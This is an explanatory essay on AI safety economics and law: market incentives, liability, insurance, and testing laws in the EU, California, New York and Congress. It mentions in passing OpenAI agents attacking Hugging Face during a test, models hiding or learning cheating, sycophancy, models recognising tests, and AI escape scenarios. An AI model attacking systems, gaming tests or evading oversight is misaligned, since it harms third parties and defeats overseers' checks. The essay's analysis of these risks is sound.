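Narayanan and Kapoor use self-driving cars as their main example of safety helping companies succeed. Waymo had a reputation for caution and became the leader in safety, which they think contributed to its success. Cruise expanded more aggressively, had worse results, and was due to shut down in 2025. Uber's self-driving unit had a notoriously lax safety culture, and Uber had to sell it. Tesla has been accused of using its customers to test unfinished software and was facing lawsuits.

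They may be right, but customers play little part in their account. They write that a big reason Cruise fell behind was the loss of its licence, which the authorities took away. Scientific American reports that Cruise had valued speed of development and expansion over safety and, unlike the other leading driverless ride-hailing companies, had no chief safety officer. Passengers could have learned this and switched to Waymo, but neither account suggests that many did. Four companies are also a very small sample, and they differed in many ways besides safety, including how much money their owners could spend.

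Waymo's example shows that a good safety record can be worth advertising. According to Noema's *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage*, the best safety results so far come from Waymo, the only robotaxi company to publish data detailed enough for a fair comparison with human drivers. If passengers treated a failure to publish such data as a bad sign, Waymo's competitors would be under pressure to publish it too, but Tesla and Amazon's Zoox have launched robotaxi services without doing so.

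Even Waymo's record is hard for a passenger to interpret. In May 2025 Waymo recalled more than 1,200 vehicles after repeated collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers, Semafor reported. The June 2026 recall over construction zones covered all its cars, and Noema reports that the company also suspended highway driving. These faults were common enough for the company to find and try to fix. They don't show that the cars are more dangerous than human drivers, and a company that promptly reports faults and recalls its cars may look worse than one that doesn't.

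Deaths are rarer, so they take much longer to learn from. Suppose human drivers cause one death every 100 million miles. By the same rule that evaluators use for test runs, a robotaxi company's cars would need to drive 300 million miles without causing a death before anyone could be 95% confident that they caused fewer deaths per mile than human drivers. Each major software update weakens the evidence from earlier miles. Zipper (2026) concluded in a January Bloomberg feature, *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?*, that we don't yet know.

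It is even harder for customers to learn from AI failures that could kill thousands of people, because they can't let even one happen before deciding which models are safe. A model with a one-in-a-million chance per year of causing such a catastrophe would probably look the same to customers for years as one with a one-in-a-hundred chance. The riskier model might sell better if it were slightly faster.

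Demand for safety can also be too strong. Semafor attributes the slow commercial rollout of Google's driverless cars to the company's understanding of the risk. It cites a 2017 report by the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, which found that introducing the cars once they were slightly safer than human drivers, instead of waiting for much safer ones, could prevent hundreds of thousands of deaths over three decades. Similarly, in the model by Han and colleagues, a high chance of discovery makes developers act more safely than is best for them as a group when the race is long and the risk of setbacks is low. But that calculation counts only the developers' own gains and losses, so it doesn't show whether the public would be better off.

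### Harm to people who aren't customers

A customer has little reason to pay for safety that protects somebody else. Askell and colleagues illustrate this with a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagens whose brakes might fail, which would endanger pedestrians and other drivers as well as the cars' buyers.

Suppose an AI agent has a 1% chance of causing an accident that does $100 million of damage, and a test that costs $200,000 would cut the chance to 0.2%. The test is worth running because it prevents $800,000 of expected damage. But if customers would suffer only a tenth of the damage, they will pay at most $80,000 more for the tested agent. The company would then lose at least $120,000 by running the test, even if its customers know exactly what the test achieves.

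Waymo's trouble with school buses is a real case of this kind. Skeptic's *Driverless Cars and Human Error* describes a suspected software fault that let cars slow down or stop for a school bus and then drive on while its stop arm was out. The passenger would arrive a little sooner, but children crossing the road would be in danger. Waymo has some commercial reason to fix the fault, since passengers may care about children and a death would badly damage its business. Yet it was officials who reported the later violations and investigated the company.

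Some accidents happen before a product reaches customers. The OpenAI agents that attacked another company, Hugging Face, in July 2026 were taking an internal test. OpenAI still paused some of its training afterwards, so a public failure can change a developer's behaviour even when it hasn't harmed a customer, but that pressure depends on the public finding out.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a very large company could do enormous damage before its customers left. They give the example of an agent that controls almost every consumer device and causes widespread data loss. They propose avoiding such concentrations of power. They treat an agent that escapes and copies itself as a separate, more speculative risk, which they would address mainly by making the rest of society harder to damage.

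### Customers who want something else

Customers can know what a product does, suffer the consequences themselves and still choose the less reliable one. Many people liked the flattering version of GPT-4o in OpenAI's trial. Narayanan and Kapoor raise a similar problem with social media, where competition from TikTok pushed other companies to fill their feeds with more recommended content. They think market forces arguably failed to align the companies' revenues with what was good for society. Tracing a harm to a social media feed is much harder than tracing an injury to a car, so social media companies' reputations suffer less.

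Tests can at least reveal these faults. Gray Swan measures sycophancy and dark patterns, which are designs that manipulate users. Gemini 4 Hydrogen scored 17.0% on sycophancy and 30.7% on dark patterns. A business that buys a chatbot for its employees might prefer a lower score, because flattery leads to bad decisions at work. A company that sells a chatbot to the public and profits when people keep talking to it has less reason to want a lower score. Some users do object to flattery, however. About 9% of the complaints that Reward Hacking in the Wild collected were about sycophancy, although the complaints came mostly from sites popular with programmers.

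Easy switching doesn't always favour safety either. Customers who can switch models in an afternoon can leave a slow or expensive one as quickly as an unreliable one. Jan Leike's worry that a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive rests on this. Switching rewards the qualities customers notice first, and they usually notice speed, price and ability before a rare fault.

### The research that customers pay for

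Companies that sell AI agents have a strong commercial reason to study faults that are frequent, visible and harmful to the buyer. These include misread instructions, deleted files and programs that don't work. Robotaxi companies have the same reason to study crashes that injure passengers. Companies are likely to use better research on such faults even if no law requires it, since each improvement makes their products easier to sell.

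Some of this research may also reduce dangers that customers never think about. InternetUA describes an Anthropic study from August 2026 in which models that had learned to cheat during training later misbehaved in more serious ways. If this holds generally, a developer that responds to programmers' complaints by stopping its agents from cheating on programming tasks also makes them less likely to do something much worse.

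The benefit depends on how the developer removes the cheating. Customers punish only the cheating they see, so the incentive they create is much like the penalty Google accidentally applied to its model, which then hid more of its shortcuts. A developer that judged its progress by complaints could make the same mistake without knowing it, while its sales rose.

Detecting hidden cheating is therefore among the kinds of research that customers are least likely to fund. They also have little reason to pay for work on catastrophes that have never happened, on accidents inside AI companies, or on keeping a model's reasoning readable when a less readable model does the job better. Companies, in turn, have less reason to fund research that they will publish, because rivals can use the results without sharing the expense.

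Companies do some of this work anyway. Anthropic paid for and published the experiments in which ethical advice improved Claude's behaviour in unfamiliar situations, and Google published its failed penalty. Askell and colleagues warn against assuming that companies care only about profit, since the people who run them and work for them often care about the effects of their products. Large buyers and insurers could add to the pressure by demanding independent tests before signing a contract. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a follow-up by Narayanan and Kapoor, notes that people on both sides of the AI debate support requirements for transparency and auditing, which would give buyers better information. It adds that the US federal government had yet to take concrete action.

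## Liability and insurance

Liability is the legal duty to compensate people one has harmed. Customers have little reason to pay for a test that protects strangers, but a court can make a developer compensate strangers who are hurt. In the earlier example, an AI agent had a 1% chance of doing $100 million of damage, and a $200,000 test would cut that chance to 0.2%. If the developer had to compensate everyone the agent harmed, the test would save it $800,000 in expected damages, so it would run the test out of self-interest.

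### Negligence and strict liability

Under strict liability, a developer pays for the harm its product causes no matter how careful it was, while under negligence it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. American lawyers often explain reasonable care with a formula from the judge Learned Hand, who wrote in a 1947 case that a precaution is required if it costs less than the expected harm it prevents. Under this formula, it would be negligent to skip a test that costs $200,000 and prevents $800,000 of expected harm.

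| Developer's expected cost | Skips the test | Runs the test |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | $1,000,000 | $400,000 |
| Negligence | $1,000,000 | $200,000 |

The developer runs the test under both strict liability and negligence. The tested agent still does $200,000 of expected harm, which the developer bears under strict liability and the victims bear under negligence.

The liability rule affects which products a developer releases. If the agent would earn $300,000 before the cost of the test, a developer under negligence makes $100,000 by releasing it, even though the agent causes $200,000 of harm to other people. Under strict liability, the developer would have to pay for that harm and would lose $100,000, so it doesn't release the agent.

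The choice between strict liability and negligence also affects research. Suppose a $100,000 research project would remove the remaining risk. Under strict liability, the project saves the developer $200,000 and is worth funding. Under negligence, it saves the developer nothing unless a court decides that a reasonable developer would have done the research. Negligence is therefore better suited to accidents where a company didn't use a known safeguard than to accidents where nobody had looked for the fault.

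### Damages in the two-developer race

In the two-developer game, skipping the test gains a developer 23 if its rival tests and 25.4 if its rival skips. An expected penalty above 25.4 for skipping makes testing the better choice whatever the rival does. With a penalty between 23 and 25.4, each developer does best by copying the other.

A court awards damages only after a disaster, so the award has to be much larger than 25.4. If both developers skip testing, each has a 50% chance of winning and the winner has a 10% chance of disaster, so each has a 5% chance of having to pay. Under negligence, the damages therefore have to exceed 25.4 / 0.05 = 508. Under strict liability, a developer that tests still has a 0.4% chance of paying. Testing then lowers the chance of paying by only 4.6 percentage points, so the damages have to exceed 25.4 / 0.046, or about 552. Either way, the damages must be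 more than five times the prize of 100, and the disaster destroys that prize.

Damages still deter better than a disaster that hurts both developers equally. When the disaster hurt both, the loss had to exceed 1,588 before a developer with a careless rival did better by testing, because it could still suffer from its rival's disaster.

Suppose that a disaster does 300 of harm to outsiders and that courts make the responsible developer pay all of it. These are a developer's payoffs under strict liability:

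| Payoff to a developer that | if its rival tests | if its rival skips |
|---|---|---|
| tests | 46 | 18.4 |
| skips | 48 | 30 |

Both developers still skip testing and get 30 each, when they could have had 46. Each now counts the harm to outsiders, but not the loss to its rival when it takes the prize. A negligence rule does slightly better in this example because a developer that tests owes nothing. If its rival tests, a developer gets 49 by testing and 48 by skipping, so both will test if each expects the other to. Even liability that works perfectly can reduce the gain from skipping tests in a race without removing it.

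### Proof, delay and industry custom

In practice, courts make developers pay for less than the full harm. Suppose half the agent's victims can't prove that it caused their losses. Under strict liability, the test then saves the developer $400,000 instead of $800,000. Or suppose every victim wins, but the developer pays eight years later and discounts future costs by 10% a year. The test then saves about $373,000. Either saving exceeds the test's $200,000 cost, but with both problems together the saving falls to about $187,000 and the developer skips the test.

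Causation is hard to prove when several people or systems contributed to an accident. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, thinks courts are unlikely to hold developers liable for various harms that arise when many AI agents interact, because it is hard to tell which agent caused them. Even a case involving one car and one driver can take years to resolve. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla one third responsible for a fatal 2019 crash in which a driver using its Autopilot software had taken his eyes off the road. It ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter.

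Negligence raises a further problem, because courts often look at what the rest of the industry does when they decide how much care was reasonable. If competition leads every developer to give outside evaluators one week, each developer can defend that as normal practice, and competition would then also have set the legal standard.

American courts can reject the defence that a company followed industry custom. In 1932 Judge Learned Hand's court held the owner of two tugboats liable for sending them out without working radios, which would have warned their crews of a storm, even though most tugs didn't carry radios. But it is harder for a judge to tell what another week of testing an AI system would have found than what a radio would have done.

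Industry custom can also help claimants. Bengio and colleagues report that 12 companies published or updated frontier safety frameworks in 2025, most of them under no legal duty to do so. If a company ignores precautions that it or its competitors have promised, a claimant can point to those promises for comparison. That possibility gives the company's lawyers a reason to prefer vague promises.

### European and American law in December 2026

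The European Union has partly addressed the difficulty of proof. Its revised Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, and treats software, including AI, as a product whether it runs on a device or in the cloud. Liability is strict, so a claimant has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not carelessness. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume the defect or the causal link when technical complexity would make it excessively difficult to prove.

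Only people, not companies, can claim under the directive, and only for certain losses, such as death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data, so Hugging Face could not have used it against OpenAI. A maker can usually escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. This defence weakens the incentive that strict liability gives developers to look for unknown faults.

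A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made claims based on fault easier to prove. The European Commission introduced it in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. Claims outside the Product Liability Directive still depend on each country's law.

The United States has no federal statute on liability for AI accidents. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, would create one for models' unintended actions against third parties. Victims rely mainly on state law, and judges are still working out how it applies to chatbots. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let Megan Garcia pursue product liability claims against Character.AI, a chatbot company, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. The judge treated the app as a product for the claims about its design, and declined at that stage to rule that the chatbot's output was protected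 speech.

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself after months of conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI. They alleged, among other things, that the company had compressed months of planned safety evaluation of GPT-4o into one week to launch ahead of Google. Newspaper reports about that week could therefore be evidence of negligence. But to win on this point, a claimant has to show that longer testing would have found the fault and prevented the death.

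Settlements leave such questions open. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the court dismissed Garcia's case in January 2026 after the parties agreed to settle. No jury decided whether the chatbot was defective or had caused her son's death.

### Defendants who cannot pay

A developer is judgment-proof if it can't pay the damages a court would award. Liability only partly deters such a developer. The Harvard economist Steven Shavell analysed the consequences in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). Under strict liability, an injurer takes too little care whenever its assets are smaller than the harm it could do. Under negligence, it takes too little care only if its assets fall below a lower threshold, because taking reasonable care frees it from liability.

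In the AI agent example, a developer under strict liability runs the $200,000 test only if it has more than $25 million to lose, because the test lowers its chance of losing everything by 0.8 percentage points. Under negligence, the threshold is $20 million. A developer worth $30 million would therefore run this test under either rule, even though it could pay for less than a third of the damage. If a developer under strict liability could choose among many levels of testing, it would start dropping the most expensive ones as soon as its assets fell below $100 million.

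Character.AI may turn out to be a defendant of this kind. Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* reports that the company, its founders and Google settled Garcia's case and four others in January 2026. Nine months later, Character.AI filed for bankruptcy with more than $50 million in debt, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*.

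Character.AI announced the winning bids for its assets in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). One buyer offered just over $32 million for the platform, and Disney offered $20 million for a licence to some of the company's intellectual property and for some of its legal claims. A court is due to consider the sales on December 7 and 8. Character.AI has asked to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), so a new owner could keep running the chatbots without taking on any of the old lawsuits. People with claims would have to seek payment from the sale proceeds, along with the company's other creditors. The early court filings that Bot Mutiny reviewed in *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) did not address how the lawsuits would be treated.

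Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, reports that Character.ai partly blamed its legal costs for its bankruptcy but described a business that was unsustainable even without them. In 2025 it spent about $10 million a month on computing, while its monthly revenue never exceeded $5.3 million.

There is also no evidence that Character.AI neglected safety because it expected to go bankrupt. In November 2025, the company stopped letting under-18s have open-ended conversations with its chatbots, after families sued and regulators intervened. This is some evidence that liability made it more careful, although the lawsuits came too late to protect the children they concerned.

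The case is also weak evidence of whether frontier developers could pay. Trout considers a bill of $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each have net assets in the hundreds of billions of dollars and could almost certainly pay it. Smaller companies such as Mistral and Cohere probably couldn't. OpenAI and Anthropic were harder to judge, because most of their assets were intangible and they might have had to raise the money from investors just after a disaster. Trout's figures date from the first half of 2025, and both companies have grown a lot since.

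Whether a developer can pay damages depends on the size of the accident as well as the size of the company. A developer that could easily pay for a rigged test or a deleted database might be judgment-proof for a cyberattack that shut down a country's hospitals. No company could pay for a catastrophe that killed millions of people.

### Punitive damages for near misses

Courts can't make a developer pay damages for a catastrophe that bankrupts it or leaves nobody to sue, but they can make it pay for smaller accidents that could have become catastrophes. In a 2024 paper, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, proposed adding punitive damages in these near misses to cover the risk that the developer took. Courts normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless behaviour, and Weil would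 drop that requirement in these cases.

Suppose an AI agent that escapes its developer's control has a 99% chance of doing $10 million of damage and a 1% chance of doing $1 trillion. The expected harm of an escape is about $10 billion. If the developer can pay at most $20 billion, ordinary liability costs it an average of only about $210 million per escape, or 2% of the expected harm. Adding $9.9 billion of punitive damages whenever the damage is $10 million would raise the average payment to about $10 billion. The developer could afford each award, so it would have a reason to prevent escapes.

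But $9.9 billion is 990 times the actual damage. The US Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional, and in 2007 that juries may not use them to punish a defendant for harming people outside the lawsuit. The Court has sometimes let courts consider harm that might have happened, so a larger award might be defensible. If courts capped punitive damages at nine times the compensation, the average payment per escape would be about $300 million, or 3% of the harm, and the proposal would achieve almost nothing in this example.

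The court also has to know what share of escapes would be catastrophic. If it assumed one in 100 and the true figure were one in 1,000, the award would be about ten times too large. Experts disagree by more than a factor of ten about the most serious AI risks, and a near miss is often the first evidence that a risk exists. Large awards would also give developers a strong reason to hide near misses. A developer may be slow to notice one, as OpenAI was with the attack on Hugging Face.

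Trout instead objects that Weil puts too much weight on companies' inability to pay. Trout guesses that Sam Altman and Elon Musk wouldn't behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents. Companies racing for a market they expect to be enormous care more about winning it. This is only an intuition, but the two-developer game also suggests that damages large enough to deter an ordinary company may not deter one in a race.

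### When insurance makes developers safer

Lawmakers can also deal with judgment-proof companies by requiring them to hold a minimum amount of assets or buy liability insurance. Shavell (2005) compares these two remedies. A drawback of insurance is moral hazard, meaning that people take less care when someone else will pay. Whether insurance makes a developer safer depends on how much the developer could have paid without it and on how the insurer sets the premium.

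The table shows how much the $200,000 test saves two developers under strict liability. The insurance covers the full $100 million, and its premium equals the damages the insurer expects to pay.

| | Developer with $10 million | Developer with over $100 million |
|---|---|---|
| No insurance | $80,000 | $800,000 |
| Insurance, lower premium for tested agents | $800,000 | $800,000 |
| Insurance, same premium for all agents | $0 | $0 |

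Insurance makes the poorer developer run the test, but only if the insurer can tell which agents have passed it. If the insurer can't tell, the test saves neither developer any money, and the richer one stops testing. The poorer developer won't buy insurance voluntarily, because it would be paying for damages it could otherwise escape through bankruptcy. Some evidence suggests that a legal requirement helps. Trout cites Judson Boomhower's 2019 study of oil and gas drilling, in which environmental outcomes improved once producers had to be insured.

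Trout notes that besides setting premiums, insurers can carry out inspections, set conditions for coverage, and require deductibles, which leave the customer to pay the first part of any loss. Some insurers also fund research. American car insurers jointly pay for an institute that develops safety technology and rates how well cars protect people in crashes. Such research benefits the whole industry, so no single carmaker has much reason to pay for it.

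Some insurers have underpriced risks to win business, or helped customers avoid liability through superficial compliance and hiding information. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff warned in 2025 that cybersecurity, where people had also hoped insurers would reduce risk, showed the limits of relying on them for AI safety. An insurer that wanted to test a model would also need the time and access that outside evaluators often lack.

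Trout concludes that insurers add least to the prevention of small accidents that harm customers, because customers already push companies to prevent those, and most to the prevention of catastrophes that harm other people. Existing coverage is almost the reverse. Brokers generally expect current policies to cover most of the AI accidents seen so far, such as chatbots giving false information. Catastrophes are largely uninsured, because policies almost always exclude warlike acts, radiological harm and failures of critical infrastructure, and cap what the insurer will pay for a single claim.

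Insurers have begun to exclude smaller AI risks too. Verisk, which writes standard wording for many American policies, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability insurance from January 2026. Exclusions don't require inspections or fund research, but they can still affect safety, depending on who is left with the risk. A company that can pay for its own accidents has more reason to prevent them once it loses its cover, but one that can't pay has no added reason, and its victims can no longer get compensation from an insurer. Business customers often require their suppliers to have liability insurance, so a developer might also accept outside testing to get its cover back.

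Trout proposes that governments require a few leading developers to buy cover for catastrophes from one specialised insurer, ideally one that the developers own together. A single insurer could learn from every developer's near misses and wouldn't have to cut its prices to compete. Trout works for an AI insurance company, but the company did not fund the paper. Trout accepts that such an insurer is unlikely to emerge without a law. The cover would also be capped at around $20 billion, so it couldn't make developers account for the full harm of a larger catastrophe.

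### Where liability needs regulation

Shavell argued in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) that liability has an advantage over regulation when companies know more about their risks than a regulator does. It can also be cheaper to run, because courts act only after harm. The advantage shifts to regulation when companies couldn't pay for the harm or would probably never be sued.

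Frontier developers know much more about their models than any government does, which favours liability. But the damage from the worst accidents could exceed what developers can pay, and harm spread over millions of people, or caused by many interacting agents, may never lead to a successful claim. Shavell thought activities that seriously endanger health or the environment should generally face direct constraints.

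*A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983) found that using both liability and regulation is generally better than relying on either alone. For example, a regulator that knows little about a particular model could require every developer to test for at least two weeks. Liability would then give a developer a reason to test for longer if it knows its own model is unusually risky and it can pay damages.

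## Laws that require testing

A regulator can fine a developer for skipping a test even if nothing goes wrong, whereas a court can order damages only after the developer's model has hurt someone. Smaller penalties are therefore enough to deter developers from skipping tests. In the two-developer game, a developer gains at most 25.4 by skipping the test, on a scale where the prize is worth 100. Damages have to exceed 508 to cancel that gain, because a developer that skips the test has only a 5% chance of having to pay them. A fine has to exceed only 25.4 if the regulator always finds out, about 51 if it finds out half the time, and 254 if it finds out one time in ten.

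If the fine for not testing is large enough, both developers test and each gets 49 instead of 45. So a developer can sensibly ask for a rule that it wouldn't follow alone. The rule has to cover its rivals too, which is why Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, wants a law requiring independent monitors at every AI company.

A regulator can also directly remove the head start a company gains by skipping tests, by barring the release of any model until the regulator has seen its test results. Breaches are easy to detect because releases are public. But a company can still secretly use an untested model internally, or run the required tests carelessly. The rule also achieves little if a developer that the rule doesn't cover is likely to win the race.

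### Laws in Europe, California and New York

The main laws on testing frontier models are California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, and the European Union's AI Act, which has an accompanying code of practice. The RAISE Act doesn't take effect until January 1, 2027.

| | EU AI Act and code | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | August 2, 2025; two years later for models already on sale | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
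| Who is covered | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10^25 training operations | Developers of models above 10^26 training operations, with more duties if revenue exceeds $500 million | Same as California |
| What they must test or disclose | Evaluate systemic risks throughout the model's life and report on them | Publish a safety framework and summaries of risk assessments | Same as California |
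| By when | Report before release; some incidents within 2 days | Summaries before release; incidents within 15 days | Summaries before release; incidents within 72 hours |
| Who checks | The European Commission's AI Office | State emergency office and attorney general | New state oversight office and attorney general |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

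The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) is a voluntary way to comply with the AI Act, and Meta declined to sign it that year. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, described the code's safety chapter as the clearest account so far of how the EU expects companies to test frontier models. Under the code, evaluations are integral to the whole life of a model, so a single test before release is not enough.

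The American laws don't prescribe specific tests. A large developer must publish a framework describing how it assesses catastrophic risks and uses outside assessors, and it can be fined for breaking that framework. California and New York require identical frameworks, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. But a company that promised outside assessors three days of testing could lawfully give them only three days. Because each developer still decides how much testing to do, a careless one can still get ahead of its competitors by testing less.

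Publication can still help in a stag hunt, where developers will test if they believe their rivals are testing. It also gives lawmakers information. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, explains that policymakers risk locking in bad rules if they act early and leaving people exposed if they wait. SB 53 lets companies design their own precautions, because they have most of the expertise, and gives officials ways to check the companies' claims. Illinois has passed a similar law. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also considers compulsory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

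The American fines are too small to matter much in a race. If the prize is worth $1 billion, a developer in the two-developer game gains up to $254 million by skipping the test, and New York's largest fine would cancel about 1% of that. In Europe, a company with $10 billion in annual revenue could face a fine of $300 million, which would be enough to outweigh that gain if the company had at least an 85% chance of being caught. The AI Act set August 2026 as the date when the Commission could start imposing such fines.

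Most AI accidents also fall outside the American laws. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that a catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A robotaxi crash wouldn't qualify, and neither would a chatbot that harmed a thousand people in separate conversations.

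The reporting rules can also leave out near misses. OpenAI's agents injured nobody when they attacked Hugging Face, so New York's rules would probably cover a similar attack only if the agents had deceived their developer in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, an earlier federal draft didn't require actual harm for an incident to count, but it left out deception by the model.

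### Twenty business days

The EU code says that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. miclchen also quotes AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluations, which says that evaluators often need at least that long to assess a substantially new system. Charnock and colleagues explain that longer periods let evaluators design tests for the particular model, fix them and run them again. But longer periods also require more supervision by the developer's staff and may delay the release.

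Outside evaluators usually get less time than this. Even METR, which received GPT-5 exactly 20 business days before its release, evaluated it for only three weeks. These shorter periods aren't necessarily illegal, because the code is voluntary and its benchmark allows exceptions.

Competing developers are unlikely to wait four weeks by choice. In an earlier version of the two-developer game, each week of head start added 3 percentage points to a developer's chance of winning, so skipping a four-week test would raise that chance from 50% to 62%. Both developers would test voluntarily only if skipping the test raised it to no more than about 54%. If a law made both wait four weeks, neither would fall behind by testing.

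Evaluators need sufficient access to the model as well as time. The code calls for "appropriate" access but, as Charnock and colleagues point out, doesn't specify what that means. They describe three levels of access. At the lowest, evaluators can only question the model and know little about how the developer made it. At the middle level, they can see some of its internal workings, and at the highest they can see all of them and retrain the model. A company could meet the 20-day benchmark while giving evaluators only the lowest level of access, which could leave them unable to find an ability that the model doesn't readily show.

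### Three bills in Congress

The United States has no federal law that requires frontier developers to test their models. Six companies agreed in an accord with the White House to hire outside safety auditors by December 31 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). Three bills would go further by each creating a regulator in the Commerce Department, setting up evaluations of advanced models and letting the government block dangerous ones (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). None would override stronger state laws.

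The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. Republican congressman Jay Obernolte introduced it in July to replace a patchwork of state laws with uniform national standards, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Democratic congresswoman Lori Trahan has since revised it, and her version sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a licensing system that requires developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

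The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican, is the strictest. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models both before staff use them and before the public does. Models would have to meet government safety standards. The regulator could also limit how fast a company's models improve and require a set level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. Companies that broke the rules would face civil penalties, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

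The SAFE AI Act would create emergency powers to halt a model almost immediately, but most of its other measures would start only after 18 months, which is a long time in the AI industry. Eighteen months before December 2026, OpenAI had released neither GPT-5 nor GPT-6 Astra.

The bills also differ over who should do the testing. SAFE would use government staff, while FRONTIER and MONITOR would rely on independent organisations. Andrew Freedman runs Fathom, which backs the FRONTIER Act. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, he argues that no fixed set of rules can keep up with AI and that a competitive market of accountable verifiers would work better. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that because there are only about five frontier developers, government testing could be faster and more independent than a new private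 industry.

If developers can choose their verifiers, verifiers may compete by being lenient, as some insurers have done by underpricing risks. A regulator could avoid this by assigning verifiers itself. But government oversight can also be weak. The US aviation regulator let Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX, and two of the planes crashed, killing 346 people.

### A minimum wait before internal use

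A rule about public release doesn't cover the dangers of using a model inside the company first. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) warns that even storing a powerful model could be dangerous, because someone might steal it. AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* warns against delaying a model's release without also delaying its development and internal use. A company that has to wait four weeks before release can spend them using the model to build the next one, so it loses some sales but doesn't slow its development.

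A law could instead set a minimum wait, say 20 business days, before a company uses a new model for its own work. Evaluators would test the model during that time. The wait would also slow the race. If each model helps to build its successor and a new one takes 12 weeks, a four-week wait would stretch this to 16, and the company would produce about 3.3 generations a year instead of 4.3.

It is hard to say when the wait should begin. Developers train a model, test it and train it again, and the model may already be writing code and using software tools during reinforcement learning. If the wait starts only at the final checkpoint, staff can use the previous one without waiting. If it restarts at every checkpoint, they may never get to use the model. Lawmakers would have to decide how much a model can change before it needs another wait, but nobody has a good way to measure that change.

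Some internal use would have to continue during the wait. Evaluators need to run the model, and even that can be dangerous. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a test at the time. Safety researchers would need access too, but an exemption for them could become a loophole, because the same experiment can make a model both safer and more capable.

Breaches would also be much harder to detect than an early public release. Inspectors would need records of how the company used its computers, protection for employees who report violations, or evaluators who work inside the company. The RAISE Act will require large developers to send the state a quarterly summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. By the time officials read a summary, staff might already be using a newer model.

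### Regulators who know less than the companies

A common objection is that governments lack the expertise to judge these tests. The Institute for Security and Technology similarly argues that a testing requirement is effective only if the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal agency that tests AI models, has enough staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release.

The number of staff needed may be manageable. If five developers each release a major model every two months, CAISI would have to test 30 models a year. If a team spends 20 business days testing each model for one kind of risk, that is 600 days of work a year, so each kind of risk would need about two and a half full-time teams. Finding people with the right skills is probably harder, because AI companies want to hire them too. If the law also covered internal checkpoints, the workload could be several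 times larger.

UK AISI is good evidence that a government can build a capable testing body. It found the fault in Claude Mythos 5 and designed a new hacking test for GPT-6 Astra. But its test of Mythos 5 caused an accident, and a regulator's tests could cause accidents too.

### Passing the test without being safe

Another objection is that developers will aim to pass the required tests and neglect everything else. This could happen even without bad intentions, as when Anthropic's honeypot training improved a model's test score but not its wider behaviour. A regulator can make its tests harder to target by keeping them secret and changing them often.

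Keeping tests secret doesn't help if the product can recognise that it is being tested. Volkswagen sold about 11 million diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution only during those tests. Researchers noticed the discrepancy when they measured exhaust on ordinary roads. An AI model may learn to recognise tests without anyone wanting it to, so punishing companies that cheat deliberately, as Volkswagen did, would not be enough. Regulators would also need an equivalent of those road measurements, such as monitoring the model in real use.

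### Small companies and foreign rivals

Testing rules can favour large companies because much of the expense is the same whatever a company's size. A $2 million evaluation is 0.4% of annual revenue for a company that earns $500 million, but 4% for one that earns $50 million. The state laws therefore impose their heaviest duties only on companies with annual revenue above $500 million, and the July version of the FRONTIER Act also varied its requirements by size. However, a company with rich investors could train a dangerous model before it has enough revenue to reach such a threshold.

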